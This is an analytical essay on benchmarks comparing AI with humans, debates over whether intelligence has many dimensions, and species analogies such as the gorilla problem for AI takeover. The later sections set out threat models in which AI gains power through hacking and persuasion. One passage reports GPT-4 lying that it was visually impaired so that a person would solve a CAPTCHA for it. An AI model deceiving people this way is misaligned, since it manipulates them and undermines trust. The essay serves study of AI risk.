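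| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed scores only for these two models, so the totals can't be used to judge the best current systems.

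The total measures how much of an educated adult's range of abilities a system covers. The zero for storing memories means that neither model could, for example, remember the name of someone it had met the day before. The total doesn't measure how far a system exceeds people, because each area is capped at 10 points. A model gets the same 10 points for mathematics whether it matches a good student or outperforms every living mathematician. A model that far exceeded people in nine areas but scored zero in the tenth would have a total of 90.

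Weighting the ten areas equally is also an arbitrary choice, as it is in any other sum of scores. If storing memories counted for half the total and the other areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get about 32. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. The simplest alternative would be to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, which gives zero for any system with a zero in one area. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then score zero, which seems too harsh because it would hide all the progress between them.

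Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and say that the score does not directly predict which jobs AI will take over. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes the ability to act independently and does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

A deeper problem is that the ten areas come from studies of how people differ. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in AI. GPT-5 gets full marks for working memory on text and none on sound, so "working memory" seems to describe several unrelated abilities in the model. The areas are a sensible checklist of what people can do, but someone who started with AI systems would probably write a different list.

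### Measuring tasks by the time people take

METR's time horizon measures AI models by how long tasks take people. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and finds the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the model may finish them in a few minutes.

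METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the length of the task doubles. Suppose a model has even odds of success on two-hour tasks, and its odds halve with each doubling. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at one hour (a 67% chance of success), 4 to 1 at half an hour (80%), and 1 to 4 at eight hours (20%). The model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour. For work in which mistakes do serious harm, even the 80% horizon may overstate the length of task the model can be trusted with.

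METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, about sixty times as long. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. In June, it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. Precise figures for the best models therefore deserve little trust.

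Unlike a score out of 100, a time horizon can keep rising past the level of an educated adult, and it is in a unit everyone understands. But it depends on who is timed. An engineer who knows a program well may fix it in an hour when an equally good newcomer takes a day, so timing different people could change every model's horizon. The time a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. Copying out a book takes a person weeks but a language model very little effort, while some models miss things in a picture that a person sees at a glance. METR's curve works because, in its collection of tasks, models tend to fail more often on those that take people longer. The pattern may be weaker in work that depends on knowing one's colleagues or has no exact definition of success.

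### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to Chollet's idea of a fair test. ARC Prize, the organization that runs it, grew out of a set of puzzles in his 2019 paper. The test consists of small games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. The games require little outside knowledge, so ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes them as isolating abstract reasoning. It also says they make the same demands as real tasks, such as planning and adapting to new situations.

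People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard harness, which it uses to compare models like for like. It got the higher score on the same day with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text and images it has to work from.

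The higher score is arguably the fairer one. A person playing a game remembers the main points of what has happened, while a model may lose track as its context fills up. Software that manages the context could help the model as a notebook helps a student. But a developer's software may also build in some of the developer's own understanding of what such games require, in which case the score partly reflects the engineers' intelligence. Using the same standard harness for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, since it may suit some models better than others. The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are most accurately described as those of two different systems that contain the same model.

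Neither number measures how much experience the model needed. Chollet wrote that an ideal test would be impossible to practice for. A developer can train a model on many similar games even if the scored games are secret, so part of the rise since March may be due to practice. Chollet also wanted a test's designers to establish, with data, how well success on the test predicts success at real tasks. The games make demands similar to those of real tasks, which is a reason to look for such a relation but doesn't show that one exists. ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out nearly everything that people spend years learning. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

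### Which human?

"Human level" on a test depends on which humans took it. Suppose an AI system scores 80% on a medical exam on which the average adult scores 30%, the average doctor 75%, and a team of specialists with reference books 95%. The system is well above human level compared with the average adult, slightly above it compared with the average doctor, and clearly below it compared with the team of specialists.

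The three measures compare AI with different people. Hendrycks and colleagues use one educated adult, who isn't expected to know both law and medicine. METR uses people skilled in the task. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every game is about people in general and doesn't imply that any one person could solve them all. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, divide intelligence into ten faculties and propose to report where a system falls in the range of human results on each. According to Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, those results would come from a representative sample of adults. This is more informative than one cut-off, but the sample would include too few surgeons to show how a system compares with them.

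The human participants have to take the test properly. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that people, unlike algorithms, get tired and bored, so a low score may understate their ability. The opposite mistake is to compare AI with an imaginary person who never makes errors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". An example would be treating a model's grammatical errors as proof that it doesn't know the rule, while dismissing a person's as carelessness.

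Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, reject the individual human as the standard for AI. They argue that human intelligence is mainly collective, since no scientist works alone and language took thousands of years of shared effort, and they conclude that comparing AI with human intelligence is a category error. That conclusion is too strong, although beating one person at an exam is much less than outperforming a civilization. We often compare groups, as when two companies bid for the same contract, and a group of people with AI systems can compete with a group without them. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also say that AI systems work in isolation and don't cooperate, which is out of date because developers now run groups of agents that divide up work and exchange messages.

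*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argues that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other people. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, though none of them can do so alone. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores support this, since the same model scored differently with a different harness. The paper also concludes that the intelligence of different agents can't be compared on one scale, but that doesn't follow for a task that two agents share. We can put two batteries in the same circuit and see which gives the brighter light, and we can give a person and a model the same documents, tools and deadline. The result holds for that context, and a different context might reverse it.

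### Predicting which work AI can do

The best reason to give AI and people the same tests is that predicting what AI will change requires knowing how well it does paid work compared with the people who do that work now. Money already depends on this comparison. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Scientific American reports that under a 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI reaches AGI, and that a panel of experts has to verify any such claim.

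A test of how well people and a model do a job can be a sample of the work, so measurement invariance matters much less. A company could give the same hundred contracts to its lawyers and to a model, and have other lawyers grade the results without knowing which came from the model. If the hundred contracts resemble the ones it will get next year, the company can use the results without knowing whether the model is intelligent in the human sense or how many contracts it trained on. Sühr and colleagues warn that the ranking of a model and a group of people may change from one task to another, even though the ranking of several models trained on the same data often stays the same.

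An average can also hide the errors that matter most. A model and a lawyer might make the same number of mistakes, but if the lawyer misspells names and the model invents clauses, the firm can't simply replace one with the other. Most jobs also combine many tasks. A model that drafts contracts better than any of the firm's lawyers may be unable to notice that a client is hiding something, so the firm would still need a lawyer for that.

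## Can AI be smarter than humans if intelligence has many dimensions?

An AI model could be better than a law firm's lawyers at drafting contracts but worse at noticing when a client is hiding something. Some writers think comparisons between AI and people will always be mixed like this, so nobody could truthfully call an AI smarter than humans. Others reply that a system can be better in many ways at once, and that an AI wouldn't need to be better in every way to be dangerous.

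### Kelly's argument

Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, lists five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI and answers each with a "heresy". The first heresy is that intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He objects to treating intelligence like loudness, which is measured on a single scale of decibels. If intelligence worked that way, he argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas from least to most intelligent, but nobody has evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expects AI to have a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. He thinks we will want to call an AI smarter when it solves problems we can't, but that "different" is more accurate.

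He also predicts that no single AI will do everything we do better than we do it. One reason is that engineers face trade-offs, so a tool built for many jobs does each one worse than a specialized tool would. Another is that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, even though machines as a class can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely.

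Kelly's prediction that machines won't be smarter than humans is hard to reconcile with his first heresy, that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. If the phrase had no meaning, nobody could make that prediction. The prediction makes sense because it uses a clear standard, being better at everything.

The argument from trade-offs is also weaker than it looks, because a trade-off only limits what a builder can do with a fixed amount of resources. Suppose a brain divides 100 units of resources equally among ten abilities. A machine with 100 units, and the same skill per unit, could beat the brain at some abilities only by losing at others. A machine with 300 units could give 30 to each ability and win at all ten, although a specialized machine with 300 units would still beat it at any one of them. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data center can use millions of times as much,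 though it may get far less skill out of each watt. AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others too, so trade-offs between abilities have not been severe so far.

Hardly anyone has wanted one physical machine that can travel, lift and cut. Customers buy cars, cranes and lathes separately. But AI companies sell single models for a very wide range of work, so they have a reason to make one system good at many things.

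In 2017, Kelly asked AI experts for evidence that AI performance was growing exponentially, and he says in his essay that they agreed no one had a metric for it. METR's time horizon is now one, at least for software tasks, and it has grown roughly exponentially.

### Why no weighting seems right

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the case against a single scale. The idea began with Chilson's work as a doctoral student. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023) describes her proposal to discard the familiar scale from subhuman through human-grade to superhuman.

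They call the standard of human-level intelligence shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. It shifts because people stop treating an achievement as a sign of intelligence once machines can match it, as happened with chess. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reputedly said that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore.

The standard is vague because nobody knows how to combine strengths and weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine researchers who list every type of task, weight each type, test a system on all of them and calculate an overall score, perhaps with a penalty for being hopeless at something important. Their model might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. People who agree on the test results can therefore disagree about whether they amount to human-level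 intelligence. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) drew attention to the work of the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues, who say that language models already have it.

The standard is arguably unprincipled because it starts from what our species does well. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard. People learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard, and they can hold very little in mind at once. They also can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

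Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is one measurable thing that produces success at every kind of task. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of the definition ignores a large part of human thought, but including it requires deciding how much it counts. They prefer to define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that goals and environments are so varied that any way of weighting them all would be arbitrary.

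This is a good argument against a precise score, but it still allows rough comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". When metrics agree, as in Bostrom's "any reasonable metric", we don't have to choose between them. Suppose an AI leads people by 20 points on nine abilities and trails by 30 points on a tenth. It scores higher than people on any weighted average that gives the tenth ability less than 40% of the weight. Someone who thinks the tenth ability is half of intelligence would disagree, but they would have to defend that weighting.

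The charge that the human standard is unprincipled depends on why someone uses it. It would be a poor starting point for a theory of all possible minds. But a person who wants to know whether AI will replace or outwit people has an excellent reason to compare it with people. (An ape with the same worry should use apes.)

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", terms that describe how similar a system is to us. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI has no such needs, and its makers impose its goals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine abilities far above ours with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject.

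The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they also make up answers and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes. Schneider uses "hyperintelligence" for both savant systems and superintelligence, and "strict AGI" for AI that performs like a normal human on cognitive tasks. To qualify as strict AGI, a chatbot would have to lose its superhuman speed and knowledge, and no developer has a reason to remove them. AI could therefore become superintelligent without ever having resembled a human, so people who expect humanlike AI to come first might recognize superintelligence too late.

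Strange failures are easiest to see in programs that label images. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people notice no difference, yet the program gives it an absurd label. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared such programs to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone, though nobody takes them as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

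They conclude from this that bizarre failures on one or a few tasks don't rule out great general ability, and that an excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system has the broad abilities of a person with the same score.

Go illustrates the first point. In 2023 an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while drawing its replies to other parts of the board. A decent human player would have noticed the group being surrounded. The program was still far better than Pelrine at ordinary Go.

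Both conclusions have limits. Many failures of different kinds are some evidence that a system lacks an ability, especially if they persist when testers rephrase the question or supply a tool. If no failure counted, nobody could show that a system lacked an ability. Rare failures also matter more in some jobs than in others. A program that mislabels one picture in ten thousand is good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but the same error rate could be lethal in a car. A high benchmark score is poor evidence that a model has a person's whole set of abilities, but it does help to predict the model's scores on other benchmarks, because AI benchmark scores are correlated.

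*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that, on some accounts, an AI can be radically non-human and still be compared with humans on dimensions such as reasoning, planning and learning. For example, we can check whether a calculator or a child gets more sums right, even though they work in completely different ways.

### Better at every component

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true, because it only has to outperform us. He leaves open whether machine intelligence has one dimension or many. His example is playing center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major league center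 fielder is far better than Felten at all of these skills, so they are all better center fielders than he is, however much each skill counts.

A reader objected that we know the component skills of a center fielder and can measure them, but may not know those of intelligence. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have shown that an AI dominates us, but it doesn't establish Kelly's view that the claim is meaningless.

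But Felten's example may make dominance look more common than it is, because major league teams look for players who are good at all five skills. Suppose we compare an AI with a person on ten abilities, and each result is independent and equally likely to favor either side. The AI wins all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 cases, and so does the person. In the other 1,022 cases, each side is better at something, as Kelly expects.

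The odds are very different if the results are correlated. Suppose the person is equally good at all ten abilities, and we draw that level at random. We then draw the AI's level on each ability separately, from the same range. The AI still has an even chance of winning any one comparison, but a person with a low level is easy to beat at everything. The AI wins all ten if the person's level is the lowest of the eleven drawn. Each level is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of this is 1 in 11.

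The AI may also be the favorite. The table shows its chance of winning every comparison under each assumption.

| Number of abilities | Independent, even chances | Correlated, even chances | Independent, AI has a 90% chance on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 5 | About 2 in 3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | About 1 in 3 |
| 100 | About 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 101 | About 1 in 38,000 |

These are illustrations, and nobody knows the real chances. The correlations among AI benchmark scores suggest that better models will gain on people in many abilities at once. But the correlations can't rule out a human strength that every model lacks.

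Dominance on every task becomes less likely as the list of tasks grows, and impossible if the list has no limit. For example, Maria knows what number she is thinking of, and no machine that has to guess will match her at naming it. Leike and Hutter proved a mathematical version of this, that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids the problem by requiring superiority only in "virtually all domains of interest".

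Someone then has to choose the domains, preferably before seeing any results. Otherwise, a believer in superintelligence could drop every task that AI fails, and a skeptic could keep adding tasks like Maria's. The result also depends on how finely the domains are divided. A center fielder who throws better than Felten may throw worse with his left hand. Counting the same ability twice, however, changes an average but doesn't affect dominance.

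Felten thinks that if machine intelligence remains a bundle of separate abilities, it will pass ours gradually, in more and more dimensions. He doesn't expect a single day on which machines overtake us.

### Machines larger than humans

On April 1, 2017, a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody with seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height. Since there are infinitely many such metrics, the argument goes, any future machine will be larger than humans on some and smaller on others. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

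The parody works because a container ship is obviously larger than a person by any metric, so an argument that concludes otherwise must be flawed. The existence of many metrics therefore can't by itself make "larger" or "smarter" meaningless. But the parody doesn't show that a future AI will be like the ship. People rarely disagree about which of two things is larger because height, weight and volume tend to increase together. If AI is more like a very tall, thin pole, ahead of humans on some dimensions and behind on others, people could argue indefinitely about whether it is smarter.

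Another of the seven proofs is that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar but serious argument about intelligence, that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. That may be right for a company deciding whether to give its staff a new tool. It is less reassuring as an answer to warnings about AI, because it assumes that the AI is helping, and the warnings are that it might not. The person may also add very little. Strong chess players could once improve on a program's choices, but today a grandmaster who overrules the best program usually chooses a worse move.

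### Humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill us all. On the book's website, in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they answer no. They accept that more computing power may not always produce a smarter AI, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that abilities can plateau. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between AI and us.

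*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the same site, notes that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. It uses "intelligence" as a label for whatever explains this difference, which we don't yet understand well. Intelligence can still affect us, just as a forest fire can burn people who don't know the chemistry of combustion.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one species can have a large, lopsided advantage over another without a single scale of intelligence. It doesn't show that there is room for a similar gap above us. Kelly asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already near the maximum. It would be quite a coincidence if we were, since evolution had to build our brains within tight limits on size and energy, but the comparison doesn't rule it out. The prizes are also an inflated measure of what brains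 alone can do, because winning them depends on writing, schools and laboratories too.

In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Stuart Russell uses chimpanzees against Kelly more directly. He says they probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans therefore aren't smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell calls "cold comfort" to a species that survives only because we allow it. Psychologists dispute the claim about memory, because the chimpanzee in the best-known experiment had practiced far more than the people. But Kelly's own example of squirrels would support the same argument, since their memory for acorns gives them no say over what happens to the forest.

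### How much superiority does a warning need?

Humans can control the fate of chimpanzees without beating them at everything, so an argument that AI is dangerous doesn't need to assume that AI will beat humans at everything. Carlsmith sets a much lower requirement in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The AI must outperform the best humans on "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It must also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what it would gain from power over people. It can consist of many smaller systems working together, so even if Kelly is right that no one entity will do everything better than us, we may be no safer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lowers the requirement further,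 to AI that performs many important tasks at or above human level.

The table shows how far the arguments about dimensions affect each version of the warning.

| What the warning requires | If no weighting is correct | If AI stays strange |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority at every possible task | Doesn't matter, since no system could meet the requirement | The warning fails |
| Superiority in virtually all domains of interest | The warning survives if someone lists the domains | The warning becomes less likely to come true |
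| Superiority at a few tasks that bring power | The warning survives | The warning survives unless a weakness ruins the AI's plans |
| An intelligence explosion | The warning survives if someone names an ability that grows | The warning survives if AI research is one of the strengths |

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion can work without a general scale of intelligence if what grows is skill at designing AI. It would then support fewer conclusions about how good the resulting machines would be at anything else.

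One of the strongest objections to Carlsmith's version is that a plan to gain power has many steps, and an AI that is brilliant at hacking may be hopeless at something else the plan requires. Like the other strong objections, this one has little to do with whether intelligence can be ranked. If a plan has ten steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 60% of the time. If the AI has only a 10% chance on one of those steps, the plan succeeds about 6% of the time. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a similar point in AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* He expects that any AI attempting something very big will run into trouble with things it does badly. He doesn't think this removes the risk of extinction, but he expects the danger to look weirder than it does in stories where the AI smoothly solves every problem.

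An AI can also work around a weakness, just as people who can't see in the dark turn on a light. Schneider mentions that GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, by claiming to be visually impaired. The AI's opponents also have to find a weakness before they need to exploit it. Pelrine learned his trick against the Go program from another program, which had found it by playing the Go program more than a million times. People facing a hostile AI might get only one attempt.

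Kelly also objects to "thinkism", his term for the mistake of supposing that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No one could work out how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature. Scientists have to run experiments and wait for the cells to age. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would cure cancer or build a new weapon within a week. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI would make fast progress in persuasion or hacking, where it may learn within minutes whether an attempt has worked.

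### What would count against each side?

No experiment could refute the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but the predictions that go with it could fail. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines in some ways as long as the two have different architectures. To test this, skeptics could list things people do easily and keep the test questions secret. The prediction would be wrong if one system beat trained people at everything on the list and testers looking for bizarre errors found no more than people make. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose within months, which is some evidence against the prediction, though from a single kind of task.

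Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would seem less likely if strange failures remained as common as ever while test scores rose. Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that these failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". They may still be becoming rarer, but finding out requires counting them in the same way for each new generation of models. Superintelligence would also seem less likely if developers found that each improvement in one ability now made another worse.

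Evidence about Carlsmith's version has to come from the tasks that bring power. Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted by a reader on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at two of these tasks, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, says their predictions have been falsified or soon will be. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This counts against the prediction but doesn't quite refute it, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against the giver's interests. A fairer test would compare AI with a team of trained people at getting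 volunteers to do something they had said beforehand they didn't want to do.

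## What does the comparison with species imply about human extinction?

An AI that outdid people only at hacking, persuasion and a few other tasks might still take control from us. Many people who fear this outcome point to what humans have done to other animals. But most species don't exterminate one another, which is a reassuring precedent. Both arguments assume that relations between species are a good guide to relations between people and AI.

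### The gorilla problem

About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future except the one we allow them. Russell begins a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with this story, in a passage that the AI safety researcher Scott Emmons quotes. Russell asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines, and calls this the gorilla problem.

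In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that our intelligence gives us power over other species and that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence. We will therefore have to keep power forever over things more powerful than ourselves. Russell also calls a single scale of intelligence "completely inapplicable" to AI, because a search engine remembers well but can't plan, while a chess program plans well but can't remember. So his argument requires only that machines be better than us at whatever gives us power over other species.

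Ngo calls his version the "second species" argument. *AGI safety from first principles* claims that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all four of these things will happen:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
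4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident in premise 1, then 4, then 3, then 2, assuming in each case that the lower-numbered premises are true. He gives no figures, but probabilities of 90%, 60%, 70% and 80% for premises 1 to 4 would fit his ranking and imply about a 30% chance that all four are true.

Premise 2 is also where the comparison with our own species is most likely to mislead. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo concedes that he may have relied too much on anthropomorphism when he reasoned about goals. He writes that humans took over the planet through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. A machine could have our abilities without that drive. Ngo still expects AI to have large goals, because training often rewards the pursuit of goals and a system may come to apply its goals more widely than it did in training.

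Russell assumes less about motives. He thinks a very competent machine is dangerous if people give it a fixed objective that leaves something out, just as people in stories leave something out of their first two wishes and have to use the third to undo them.

Ngo concludes that humanity would lose control of its future, but this does not imply extinction. Gorillas have lost control of their future without dying out. There are only about a thousand mountain gorillas, but their numbers have grown since the 1980s because people protect them. Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also ends with humanity permanently losing power, which he counts as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. In 2021 he put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. An argument for extinction needs a further reason why an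 AI in control would kill everyone or make the Earth unlivable.

Carlsmith also gives reasons to distrust the comparison with apes. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. A lone human without education might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, because so much of our power comes from culture. (This is less reassuring about AI, since a language model's training data already contains a great deal of our culture.) He considers it more important that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can steer much of how they build AI, though he leaves open whether they will steer it well enough.

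### Does the more intelligent species win?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 reply to such warnings, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, reject the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" wipe out less intelligent ones. They know of no species except ours that has exterminated a less intelligent one. They also point to cases in which less intelligent species harmed more intelligent ones, such as the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian period, which probably helped to kill many animals.

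They then list three ways one species can end another: competing for the same resources, hunting or consuming it, or changing the climate or surroundings so that it can't survive. In their view, none of these applied to AI at the time. AI got its energy and chips from people instead of competing for them, and it couldn't physically hunt anyone. People controlled its effect on the climate, which was small compared with that of construction and transport. They expect mutualism, a relationship in which both sides benefit, because AI depends on people.

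The list leaves out disease. In recent decades, a fungus that infects the skin of frogs has wiped out dozens of species, though it has no brain and cannot plan. Richards and colleagues do mention biological weapons, but as weapons that governments might put under AI control, and they think people would have a chance to intervene before that happened.

Richards and colleagues don't rule out extinction by AI, but they think it so unlikely that making it a global priority resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so this reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice. The objection is fair against anyone who argues that way, but Ngo warns against claiming that AI safety would deserve priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%. He says most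 researchers in the field think the chance is much higher. The disagreement is therefore about how likely catastrophe is, and the comparison with species matters only if it changes that estimate.

### What the plants did

The Late Devonian extinction, about 372 million years ago, wiped out around 80% of marine fauna, according to *Recurring marine phosphorus spikes during major palaeozoic mass extinctions and climate change*. Spreading forests may have caused it. Under this hypothesis, their roots broke up rock and released phosphorus, a nutrient that rivers carried to the sea, where it made plankton multiply. When the plankton died, microbes decomposed them and used up the oxygen in the water, and animals suffocated. Dead plankton also carried carbon into the seabed, which took carbon dioxide out of the air and cooled the planet. Tropical seas cooled by more than 5°C.

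Some of the evidence comes from a study of phosphorus in ancient lake sediments, described in the Geological Society of America's *Linking Mass Extinctions to the Expansion and Radiation of Land Plants*. If different plants colonized different regions at different times, they would have sent nutrients into the sea in pulses, which could help explain why the Devonian had at least six marine extinctions. But the lakes were all in one region. Filippelli, Smart and colleagues (2023) put the lake records into a model of the Earth's chemistry and found that the phosphorus was enough to remove oxygen from large parts of the ocean. Massive volcanic eruptions gave similar results, so they concluded that plants and volcanoes probably both contributed.

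However, Percival, Bond and colleagues found no increase in phosphorus during the Lower Kellwasser Event, one of the two main pulses of the extinction, and no sign at their sites that material had washed in from land. The evidence that volcanoes caused the extinction isn't strong either. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* calls their role contentious and notes that the extinction coincided with a cooling that had begun tens of millions of years earlier. Spreading forests would explain a slow cooling better than a sudden eruption would, though the cooling could have had other causes.

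So plants were probably one cause among several. *Causes and consequences of end-Ediacaran extinction* presents two hypotheses for why the soft-bodied Ediacaran organisms disappeared about 540 million years ago. One, similar to the proposal about plants, is that early animals permanently altered the marine environment through new kinds of behavior. The other is an environmental catastrophe unrelated to those animals.

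These cases refute the claim that the more intelligent species always wins, but they don't show that we would be safe from an AI less intelligent than we are. If plants could help to kill most of the animals in the sea, a system can be dangerous without being intelligent. The plants had no goals and weren't competing with the animals they helped to kill, and much the same is true of the cyanobacteria that filled the air with oxygen. A widely used technology could do harm in this way without meeting Ngo's premises about intelligence and goals, as engines and power stations have done by changing the climate.

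People have an advantage over Devonian fish because we can measure what is happening to the air and the sea, but we may not act on the measurements.

### How much does AI depend on people?

AI systems need electricity, chips, buildings and cables, which people provide. This is the best point in Richards and colleagues' argument, and it isn't about species. They say that before a superintelligent AI could decide that people were superfluous, machines would have to do all the mining, shipping, chipmaking, construction and maintenance, including the logistics that connect them.

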